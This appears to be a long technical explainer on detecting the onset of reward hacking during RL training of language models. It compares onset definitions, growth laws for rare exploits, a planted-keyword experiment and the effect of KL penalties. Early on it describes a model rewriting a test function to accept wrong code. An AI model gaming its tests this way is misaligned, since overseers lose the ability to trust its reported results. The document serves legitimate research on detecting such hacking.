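# Detecting the Onset of Reward Hacking Before It Dominates Behavior

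## Reward hacking and when it is said to begin

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task its designers intended. The term belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to favor actions that earn a high numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Much recent work concerns language models rewarded for code that passes automatic tests or for answers that an automated judge rates highly.

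The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. The true reward measures what the designers wanted, and training usually has no access to it. Experimenters approximate it with a more complete test suite or a stronger judge, and some papers call it the "gold" or "clean" reward.

### The training loop and one exploit

In each training step, a language model samples several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. A scoring program gives every rollout a proxy reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. The next step uses the updated model. By default, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 256 rollouts.

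Their main environment also contains a clear example of an exploit. The model receives a programming problem from the practice site LeetCode, with a note that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The prompt doesn't show that function, so the model can write its own. A rollout earns 0.5 if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's own run_tests(). A model that writes a test that accepts anything therefore earns the full 3.5 for a wrong program, provided it compiles.

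How strongly such a rollout affects the update depends on the algorithm. Most of the experiments here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If a group has rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i gets the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

and the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts compile but fail, for 0.5 each, and the last one rigs the tests, for 3.5. The lone hack gets an advantage of just under 4, and each honest failure roughly −0.25. A correct program in the same position would have received exactly the same push, because only the proxy reward enters the formula.

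The objective also contains a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The trainer subtracts the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities for text have drifted from those of a reference copy, multiplied by a weight β. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, while Deng and colleagues use 0.001 by default, which leaves the model much freer to drift. The penalty may do less to prevent hacking than one would hope. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it worked like early stopping, in that the true reward at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

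### What the formal definition leaves open

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a property of two reward functions, given a set of policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here, the model). Write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of behavior raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the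 bedroom, each worth 1, no change raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Finite sets of policies always allow some less trivial unhackable pairs. The definition concerns what could happen and assumes nothing about the path optimization takes, so a coding reward with a loophole is hackable at step 0, before the model has used the loophole, and stays hackable even if the model never does. Dating the start of hacking therefore requires measuring what the model does during training.

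### Rival definitions of onset

The most common approach defines onset as the first training step t at which the hack rate H(t), the share of rollouts that use an exploit, reaches a threshold τ. Deng and colleagues set τ at one half because they want to know when hacking becomes dominant. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, set the threshold at hacking in more than 2% of rollouts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, require a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, so that a single noisy reading doesn't count as onset.

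These percentages are not all based on the same definition of a hack. Beigi and colleagues count a program as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones, so a program that is half right never counts. Deng and colleagues count failed attempts to rig the tests, as well as correct programs that come with a rigged run_tests(). A rate of 25% under one definition could be noticeably higher or lower under the other.

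Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use two signals to date the onset of reward hacking. In their test environment, CHERRL, an AI judge grades answers, and the experimenters add a bonus for a planted bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. They look for the earliest step at which the average gap between proxy and clean reward passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers using the planted shortcut passes another. They repeat this with twelve pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 16%, 20% or 24% of the maximum bonus with shortcut shares of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. They take the most frequent step as the onset, choosing the earlier one in a tie, and use the earliest and latest steps as an interval around it.

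One can also ignore the exploit and watch the outcome, dating the onset to the point where true reward starts to fall. This is the older idea. Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward in RL with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), after which further optimization does harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the "hacking threshold" and contains a proof that, under its conditions, there is at most one. A recent training run shows the shape well. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions against a cheap judge and graded it every 20 steps with a stronger one. The stronger judge's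 score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72% by step 600.

Defining onset as a fall in true reward can miss reward hacking, because true reward may never fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports runs in which between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in true reward, yet true reward leveled off instead of collapsing. Under this definition, those runs have no onset. True reward can also fall well before outright hacking is common. In the main run of Beigi and colleagues, the share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100, but the 25% criterion was not met until about step 164. Between those steps, the model produced more programs that passed the proxy tests but only some of the complete tests. Such programs lower true reward but are not counted as hacks.

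### One curve, five onsets

An invented run makes the differences concrete. Let the hack rate follow a smooth S-shaped curve,

H(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 200)/20)),

which gives 2% around step 122, 8% at step 150, 27% at step 180 and 50% at step 200. A hack earns 1 in proxy reward and 0 in true reward, a correct program earns 1 in both, and a failure earns nothing. Meanwhile the model improves at the real task: among rollouts that don't hack, the success rate starts at 30% and gains a tenth of a percentage point per step. Evaluations for the 25% rule take place every 10 steps. Now suppose some warning signal goes off at step 130. Its lead time is the number of steps between that alarm and the onset.

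| Definition of onset | Onset in the invented run | Lead time of an alarm at step 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Hack rate above 2% (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | 123 | −7 (too late) |
| True reward starts to fall | 140 | 10 |
| Gap and shortcut share cross together (Wang and colleagues) | 173 (interval 167 to 177) | 43 |
| Hack rate of 25% at two evaluations running (Beigi and colleagues) | 180 | 50 |
| Half of all rollouts (Deng and colleagues) | 200 | 70 |

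In this run, the hack rate crosses 2% 77 steps before it reaches 50%. The same alarm is therefore 7 steps late if onset is defined as 2%, but 70 steps early if it is defined as 50%. A reported lead time means little without its threshold, and a high threshold makes the detector look better. Anyone who claims an early-warning signal for the 50% onset should show that it beats simply counting hacks.

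Low thresholds are sensitive to noise. In a batch of 256 rollouts, 2% is about five hacks. At an underlying rate of 1%, roughly one batch in twenty would contain six or more by chance. Because the rule takes the first crossing, a noisy version of this run would probably trigger it about ten steps early. The fall in true reward is even harder to detect during training. It drops from 0.419 at step 140 to 0.416 at step 150, while the sampling error on 256 rollouts is around 0.03. Even at step 180 it is only 0.07 below its peak. The 25% rule is less sensitive to noise, but nobody can confirm an onset at step 180 until the evaluation at step 190.

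*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes a three-phase pattern in which a model hacks, returns to legitimate solving, and later hacks again. A first-crossing rule dates the onset to the first episode, which could be far too early if the goal is to find when hacking took over permanently. Requiring two high readings in a row doesn't help if the first episode lasts longer than that. On an easier mix of tasks, one of Wu and Tang's models never relapsed, so a first-crossing rule could assign an onset to a run that ended with legitimate solving. When a run never reaches the threshold, Deng and colleagues record the last training step as its onset. This is convenient for computing medians, but it makes a run without an onset look like one with a very late onset.

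### Abrupt along which axis?

The question of whether hacking sets in gradually or abruptly conflates three different plots. The first follows a single run over training time. Skalse and colleagues mean this plot when they write that "reward hacking can occur suddenly": proxy and true reward rise together, and then true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Wang and colleagues' intervals roughly measure how gradual the onset is along this axis, since a sharp rise passes all twelve pairs of thresholds at nearly the same step. Their narrowest interval spans 4 steps and their widest 142. Other factors can also widen an interval, though. One run had a fairly wide interval partly because the rewarded words already appeared in ordinary answers before the shortcut took hold.

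Another plot has misspecification strength on its axis, meaning how much more proxy reward the exploit earns than honest work. In CHERRL, this is the size of the bonus for the planted bias, which the experimenters set to 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Each value requires its own training run. The change would be abrupt if a slightly larger bonus led the model to hack frequently by the end of training instead of staying honest.

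The remaining axis is model capacity. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on flawed rewards. In one task, traffic controllers were rewarded for high average speed, although the real aim was short commutes. Smaller networks let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped the merging cars, which kept the main road fast but left drivers stuck on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such shifts "phase transitions", meaning capability thresholds. Each point on their plots is a separately trained agent, so whether the change across sizes is sudden or smooth doesn't determine whether the exploit develops suddenly or gradually within a training run.

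When onset is measured over training time, a warning has to come from earlier steps of the same run, while there is still time to stop it. Onset can also be measured over the strength of the flaw or the capacity of the model. The evidence then comes from other runs, with weaker flaws or smaller models, so a forecast can be ready before the run in question starts.

### A steep rise and a jump

A curve can look abrupt on any of these axes and still be continuous. The invented run takes 88 steps to go from 10% to 90% hacking. If the 20 in its formula were a 2, the same climb would take 9 steps, and an experimenter who evaluates every 20 steps could see almost no hacking at one evaluation and almost all hacking at the next. Evaluating at every step would show the points in between, unless the jump was real. For strength or capacity, finer measurement means training more runs at values close to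 the apparent break. A jump there could come from a bifurcation, where a small change in a parameter makes a stable state vanish or lose its stability.

The test is less clear-cut over training time because training proceeds in discrete updates. A useful check is whether the way the exploit grows ever changes. In the invented run it doesn't change. The odds of a hack, H/(1 − H), grow by about 5% at every step, so on a logarithmic scale they form a straight line, with no change at step 123, 180 or 200. All five onsets are points an observer has marked on one steady process. A change in the process itself would appear as a bend or break in the line.

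Averaging across runs can hide an abrupt switch to hacking. If ten runs each switch over just a few steps, but at widely different times, their mean hack rate rises gradually. Beigi and colleagues identified the onset at step 164 from curves averaged across runs, so the slope of those curves is weak evidence of how quickly any single run switched.

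## How a rare exploit grows during training

A hack rate can stay near zero for most of a run and then climb to one half within a few dozen steps, even though the training process has not changed. Two stages produce this pattern. In the discovery stage, the model has to sample the exploit by chance. In the amplification stage, each update makes the exploit a little more likely, so later batches contain more examples of it and produce larger updates.

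### Discovery

Suppose the starting model uses the exploit with probability p₀, and each training step draws N rollouts. A step then contains N·p₀ exploits on average. With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once every 39 steps. Over 200 steps the model produces 51,200 rollouts, and the chance that at least one contains the exploit is over 99%. That chance falls to 40% if the exploit's probability is 1 in 100,000, and to 5% if it is 1 in a million.

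RL can't amplify an exploit until the model first samples it. Davis and Recht (2025) make the general point in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that these algorithms can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can generate correct answers. An answer is "correct" here if the scoring program rewards it, so an exploit counts.

Sampling an exploit once doesn't always reinforce it. In GRPO, if one rollout rigs the test and the other fifteen in its group are correct programs with the same proxy reward, the rigged rollout has zero advantage, so the update doesn't reinforce it. The exploit's initial probability can also drift before the exploit is reinforced, because updates on honest rollouts change the weights that determine that probability.

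### Amplification with a single logit

The simplest model of amplification has two behaviors, the exploit with probability p and honest work with probability 1 − p. Training adjusts a single number z, the logit or log-odds of the exploit:

z = log(p/(1 − p)), so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

An exploit earns Δ more proxy reward than honest work, which makes the average reward a constant plus Δp. A small change in z changes p at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of the average reward with respect to z is Δp(1 − p). Plain policy gradient, also called REINFORCE, follows this slope with learning rate η:

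dz/dt = ηΔp(1 − p).

Multiplying by p(1 − p) again converts the change in z into a change in p:

dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)².

While the exploit is rare, its probability p grows at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p appears because the model must sample the exploit before an update can reinforce it, and the other because a given shift in the logit barely moves a probability close to zero. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyzed a similar two-action model and traced the slow start to the first factor. When they replaced RL with supervised training on the right action, so that learning no longer depended on what the model sampled, the plateaus disappeared.

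Under GRPO, the slope is also divided by the group's standard deviation, which is Δ√(p(1 − p)) for two behaviors and a large group. This gives dz/dt = η√(p(1 − p)), and hence

dp/dt = η(p(1 − p))^1.5.

In this model, a tiny reward gap Δ in the exploit's favor makes it grow as fast as a huge one would, provided nothing else makes the rewards vary.

The natural gradient goes one step further. It rescales each update by how strongly the parameter affects the model's output probabilities, which here means dividing the slope by p(1 − p). The logit then rises at the constant rate ηΔ, and

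dp/dt = ηΔp(1 − p).

This is the logistic equation. It is also the two-behavior case of replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory in which a type's share grows according to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the link between natural policy gradients and replicator dynamics for policies built from logits. The invented run in the previous section followed the logistic equation with ηΔ = 0.05.

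Integrating each equation gives the time the exploit needs to go from p₀ to one half.

| Law | Time from p₀ to 0.5 | For small p₀, roughly | Effect of a 100 times rarer start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | (1 − 2p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀) | 1/p₀ | 100 times longer |
| GRPO, large groups | 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) | 2/√p₀ | 10 times longer |
| Logistic | log((1 − p₀)/p₀) | log(1/p₀) | 4.6 time units longer |

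The time unit is 1/(ηΔ) for the plain and logistic laws and 1/η for GRPO. The laws treat training as continuous and replace random batches with their averages. When p is very low, this leaves out a lot of chance variation, since the first few exploits may occur at quite different steps in two otherwise identical runs.

### How the laws compare with published theory

Davis and Recht derive the same three cases from the function each algorithm maximizes when the reward is 0 or 1. REINFORCE maximizes p, GRPO with large groups maximizes a multiple of arcsin √p, and a variant that divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation maximizes the log-odds. In the one-logit model, differentiating each function with respect to the logit gives the same three growth laws, with Δ = 1.

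Their formula for finite groups gives a single hack among G rollouts an advantage of √(G − 1) after division by the standard deviation, and this is the maximum however rare the hack is. For a group of 16, it is just under 4, as in the previous section. Once p falls well below 1/G, nearly every group that contains a hack contains exactly one. Growth is then proportional to p² again, as in plain policy gradient, but faster by a factor of √(G − 1). The 1/√p₀ rule therefore describes GRPO only while a typical group contains several hacks, and many of the exploits most worth catching early are much rarer than that.

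The most direct theory of what GRPO does to a success rate is by Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. It includes the KL penalty and assumes that every iteration solves its optimization problem completely. In terms of logits, the success rate pₙ after iteration n satisfies

logit(pₙ) = logit(p_ref) + 1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)),

where p_ref is the success rate of the reference model, β is the penalty weight and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that any resting point of this recursion lies above p_ref, and that a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

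With a KL penalty, the GRPO growth law gives the same resting points as the recursion when ε = 0. The penalty adds a pull of −ηβp(1 − p)(z − z₀) to the one-logit model, where z₀ is the starting logit, and the resting points are where the total change is zero. Holding an exploit below one half requires β > 2/log((1 − p₀)/p₀), where p₀ is the starting rate. For a starting rate of 0.16%, that threshold is about 0.31, nearly eight times the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, so ordinary penalties barely restrain the exploit in this model.

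The two theories predict different speeds. Mroueh's plots mostly show a sharp transition, and in one case (β = 5, p_ref = 0.1%) the success rate never settles, because the first iteration of the recursion raises it from 0.1% to about 35% and the next drops it back below 0.2%. These jumps come from solving each iteration completely. Training that takes one small gradient step per batch would follow the smooth law, so the sharp transitions in Mroueh's theory are weak evidence that hacking jumps suddenly in real training.

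Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school math problems. The average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. It quickly approached 100% on some prompts, oscillated on others, and barely changed on prompts where the model had no successes at the start. These results fit the account of discovery, although the successes were correct solutions rather than exploits, and the starting rate was far higher than that of a rare exploit.

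An independent model in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) has the same slow start. In this model, a REINFORCE agent has to land on a small target. Far from the target, as the squared error increases, the chance of a hit falls exponentially and learning time grows exponentially. Learning time is therefore inversely proportional to the initial chance of a hit, up to a slowly varying factor, as in the plain law. Once the agent hits often, it converges exponentially fast.

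In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that was, by design, a mixture of two fixed behaviors. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions carrying one label and refused those carrying another, and Bob did the reverse. RL on questions with Alice's label raised the share of Alice answers to nearly 100%. Accuracy on questions with Bob's label fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were otherwise identical. This supports the view that training shifts the weights of existing behaviors, but the mixture started at 50–50, so the experiment doesn't test how a rare behavior grows.

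They also prove that under plain policy gradient, if two behaviors earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. A rare exploit should therefore become rarer relative to correct programs on problems the model already solves often, and more common on problems where attempts that don't use the exploit usually fail.

### Prime Intellect's keyword experiment

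Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) offers a rare chance to compare growth from several starting rates. The company, which runs a hosted service for RL training, planted a hack by secretly rewarding a particular word. The training reward was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where the visible reward scored the stated task, the hidden reward checked whether the word was present, and w set the balance. The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. Since a word is either in the text or not, there is no dispute about what counts as a hack.

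Most of the experiments used writing tasks with checkable rules, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences. A word's starting rate is how often the model used it before this training. To test starting rates, Prime Intellect instead asked only for a story about an ancient forest and trained separately on each word. It trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

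The table compares the results with the times the three laws predict. Each law has its own arbitrary time unit, so only the ratios within a column are meaningful.

| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Plain law | GRPO law | Logistic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 16.7 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 71 | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 222 | 29 | 5.4 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 333 | 36 | 5.8 |
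| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 637 | 50 | 6.4 |

A sixth word, "whisper", started at 84% and so had nothing to climb. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100.

The plain law predicts far too much spread. By that law, "copper" should take 20 times as long as "forgotten", but it took only about 4 times as long. The logistic law predicts too little spread. It fits "forgotten" and "midnight" closely, at 4.5 and 4.3 steps per time unit, but "ocean" and "copper" took about 8 and "tuesday" took more than 15.

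The GRPO law comes closest. Its pace is between 1.15 and 1.75 steps per unit for the first four words, with no trend as the words get rarer, but over 2 for "Tuesday". The law predicts that "copper" takes 5.7 times as long as "forgotten", while the observed ratio is 4.1.

That exception could be a measurement problem. The published starting rates are all whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect estimated them from 640 stories. If so, "tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A single appearance in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. If "tuesday" grew at the average pace of the other words, its true starting rate would be 0.08%, and one appearance would not be surprising. The same uncertainty can't reconcile the data with the logistic law. For "ocean" to have grown at the pace of the two most common words,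 its true rate would need to be near 0.005%, and three appearances would then be very unlikely.

Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above a 1% starting rate, with each doubling of the rate reducing the number of steps by 3 to 5. But only two words have starting rates between 1% and 50%, and a line fits any two points. The company also says the relationship flattens below 1% because an early "search" phase dominates. Only the near tie between "ocean" and "copper" looks flat. From "midnight" to "ocean", each halving of the starting rate added about 15 steps, compared with 3 between "forgotten" and "midnight".

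At its measured starting rate, "tuesday" should appear in a batch of 128 about once every five steps. Most of its 100 steps must therefore have gone into amplification from a very low level rather than waiting for the first sample, unless its true starting rate was much lower than measured.

### Why the GRPO law may fit for the wrong reason

According to the documentation for Prime Intellect's trainer, the default advantage is a rollout's reward minus the group average, with no division by the standard deviation. This default seems to predate the keyword experiment, since *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a large model the company trained earlier, gives the same formula. If the keyword runs used the default, they skipped the division that produces the GRPO law and in theory should have followed the plain law.

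Even with the division, the groups would probably have been too small to explain the observed ratio. The post doesn't give a group size, but an example configuration from Prime Intellect splits a batch of 128 into groups of eight. Under the finite-group formula from Davis and Recht, groups of that size mean "copper" should take about 17 times as long as "forgotten", which is much closer to the plain law's 20 times than to the observed 4 times.

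A filter in the training software could explain the discrepancy. According to Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, hosted training by default discards rollouts with zero advantage after assembling a batch, and the trainer averages the loss over the rest. When the planted word is rare, most groups don't contain it. If nothing else in the reward varies, all rollouts in those groups have the same reward and so zero advantage, and the filter removes them. The average over the remaining groups is about the same whether one group or five contained the word, so the logit moves by a roughly fixed amount in any step where the word appears.

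This produces logistic growth as long as nearly every batch contains the word, and much slower growth when the word appears less than about once per batch (a rate of 0.8% for 128 rollouts). With the filter added and groups of eight, the two-behavior model predicts that "copper" takes 3.9 times as long as "forgotten". The observed ratio was 4.1. For "tuesday", the model predicts a ratio of 5.6, but the experiment gave more than 9, so "tuesday" remains an outlier unless its true starting rate was lower.

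The filter explanation fits the first four words about as well as the GRPO law does, and it uses settings the runs may actually have had. It still rests on guesses about the group size, the filter and the absence of other variation in the reward. The optimizer could have a similar effect. *INTELLECT-3* used Muon, which largely removes the overall size of the gradient from each update, so a weak signal from a rare exploit can still cause a sizable step. The experiment has only one result for each of five words, which is too little data to tell these explanations apart. It does show that very rare behaviors can take off within 100 steps, and that their delay grows faster than a logarithm but much more slowly than 1/p₀.

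### Where a single logit is too simple

"Tuesday" may also have been slow because it doesn't belong in a forest story. Prime Intellect tracked other words during training and found that rewarding "tuesday" changed the frequency of nine of them by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" declined. The model seems to have moved toward a different kind of story, one where a weekday could plausibly appear. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such change, since a copper key fits into the usual story. The two words had similar starting rates, so a single logit can't represent the larger change in behavior that "tuesday" required.

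An exploit may also hardly grow at all during training. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems for *Investigating reward hacking*, with 26 types of exploit, each paired with a flawed checker. It trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions, on these problems in many variations of RL. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and the secure checker's rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy solutions that a weak checker accepted.

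In the keyword experiment, each time the model samples the keyword, training makes the same word more likely for the same prompt. With 26 exploits spread over hundreds of problems, a success on one problem helps on another only if the model generalizes from it. Otherwise each exploit has its own small p and its own slow start. EleutherAI suspects something like this. After supervised fine-tuning on half of the exploit types, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the other types when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. The relevant p₀ is how often a model hacks under the training prompt, which can be far below how often it hacks when asked.

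How fast an exploit grows also depends on what else training rewards. Prime Intellect found that even for one planted word, the difficulty of the visible task changed the timing considerably. Deng and colleagues found in *SimHack* that the starting rate alone doesn't determine when onset occurs.

### Seeing the rise on a logit scale

All three laws are smooth, but they look very different on an ordinary plot of the hack rate against time. In the next table, each law starts at a hack rate of 0.16%, and times are percentages of the time that law takes to reach 50%.

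| Law | Time spent below a 1% hack rate | Time left after passing 1% | Time to climb from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 83% | 17% | 4% |
| GRPO, large groups | 61% | 39% | 21% |
| Logistic | 29% | 71% | 68% |

On a linear plot, the hack rate under the plain law looks flat for more than four fifths of the time it takes to reach 50%, and then almost vertical. Yet the odds of a hack have already grown sixfold by the time the rate reaches 1%. This early growth adds less than one percentage point to the rate, but it covers more than a quarter of the distance from the starting rate to 50% on a logit scale, where equal distances mean equal multiplications of the odds.

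The logit curve is a straight line only under the logistic law. Under the plain and GRPO laws, the logit rises faster as the exploit becomes more common, even though the equation stays the same, so a bend in the curve doesn't by itself show that the process has changed. At low rates, 1/p falls in a straight line under the plain law, and 1/√p does so under the GRPO law. Plotting a run in all three ways would show which law it follows, and extending the straight line would give a rough forecast of the takeoff.

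The early part of the curve is visible only if the batches contain enough hacks to count. At a true rate of 0.16%, about four in five batches of 128 rollouts contain none, and the logit of zero is undefined. Pooling ten steps gives 1,280 rollouts, with about 2 expected hacks at a rate of 0.16% and 13 at 1%, which is enough to see the increase. Pooling delays detection somewhat, and counting works only for an exploit that someone already knows how to recognize, such as the one Prime Intellect could find by searching for a single word. If the model hasn't yet sampled an exploit, the count is zero whether the exploit's probability is one in a million or exactly zero.

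## The strength of the misspecification

The growth laws describe a single run in which the exploit's reward stays constant. Comparing runs with different exploit rewards shows the effect of the misspecification's strength. Suppose honest work earns c more clean reward than the exploit, while a flaw in the scoring gives the exploit a bonus of αb. The exploit then earns αb − c more proxy reward than honest work, which is the gap Δ in the growth laws. An experimenter can raise α while holding b and c fixed, and the exploit earns more proxy reward than honest work once α exceeds c/b.

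### Corners and critical strengths

Without constraints, the optimal policy always picks the behavior with the highest reward. Its hack rate is therefore 0 when α is below c/b and 1 when α is above it.

A partial exploit can split this jump in two. Suppose honest work earns 1 in clean reward and no bonus, padding an answer earns 0.8 and half the bonus, and outright cheating earns 0 and the full bonus. With b = 1, their total rewards are 1, 0.8 + 0.5α and α. Honest work is best up to α = 0.4, padding from there to 1.6, and cheating beyond that, so the clean reward falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0. If padding earned only 0.4 in clean reward, it would never be the best choice, and the policy would switch directly from honest work to cheating at α = 1. The change becomes nearly gradual only if there are many intermediate exploits, each the best choice for some range of α.

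*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric account that covers multi-step tasks. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the rewards as weights. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. At least one corner always maximizes the average reward. A small change in the reward usually leaves the same corner optimal, but at certain angles of the reward vector two corners tie, and past such an angle the optimum moves to the other corner.

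Their smallest example has two states, two actions, a true reward and two proxies. One proxy is about halfway between the true reward and the other proxy. Training on the more distant proxy takes the policy to a different corner, and the true reward rises and then falls on the way. They also drew random pairs of rewards in gridworlds, trees and random environments, and blended each pair in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. With more distant proxies, the drop was larger and tended to start earlier. Since the rewards were random, the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often a designer's reward would fail.

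The same geometry explains the initial rise. Picture optimization as a point moving through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both increase until the point hits a wall. The point then has to slide along the wall, and that direction may lower the true reward. Each such turn also slows the proxy's climb per unit of distance, which is what Karwowski and colleagues use for their early-stopping rule. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, training should stop at the first step where

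(J_proxy(π′) − J_proxy(π)) / ‖η′ − η‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R‖.

Here η and η′ are the occupancy measures before and after the step, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector within the space that the polytope occupies. This length is also the maximum rate at which the proxy reward can increase per unit of distance moved. For θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the rate falls below half of that maximum. Until then, no true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy can have decreased, but continuing past that point would decrease at least one.

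The rule prevented every drop in their experiments without using the true reward, which is useful in a warning signal. But because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle, it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable true reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates θ. For a language model, nobody can list the occupancy measure over all possible texts. It could be estimated from rollouts, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that these estimates may be noisy and resource-intensive.

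### A KL penalty makes the switch smooth

A KL penalty keeps the optimum away from the corners. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the standard result: the best policy under a penalty of weight β takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With two behaviors and a starting hack rate of p₀, the optimal hack rate p satisfies

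log(p/(1 − p)) = (αb − c)/β − log((1 − p₀)/p₀).

Setting the left side to zero gives the strength at which half of all rollouts hack:

α* = (c + β log((1 − p₀)/p₀)) / b.

The log-odds are about −2.2 at a hack rate of 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so the hack rate climbs from 10% to 90% over a width of about 4.4β/b. The table gives values for b = 1, c = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.001.

| Penalty weight β | α for 10% hacking | Midpoint α* | α for 90% hacking | Width |
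|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.535 | 0.645 | 0.755 | 0.22 |
| 0.005 | 0.324 | 0.335 | 0.346 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.305 | 0.307 | 0.309 | 0.004 |

A rarer exploit needs a larger bonus, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity, and with a small β the rarity hardly matters. For any β above zero, each strength has exactly one optimum, which moves continuously as the strength changes, so varying the strength causes no bifurcation. But as β shrinks, the curve gets arbitrarily close to a jump. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this limit more generally, showing that with a small enough β, any advantage in success rate outweighs closeness to the starting model.

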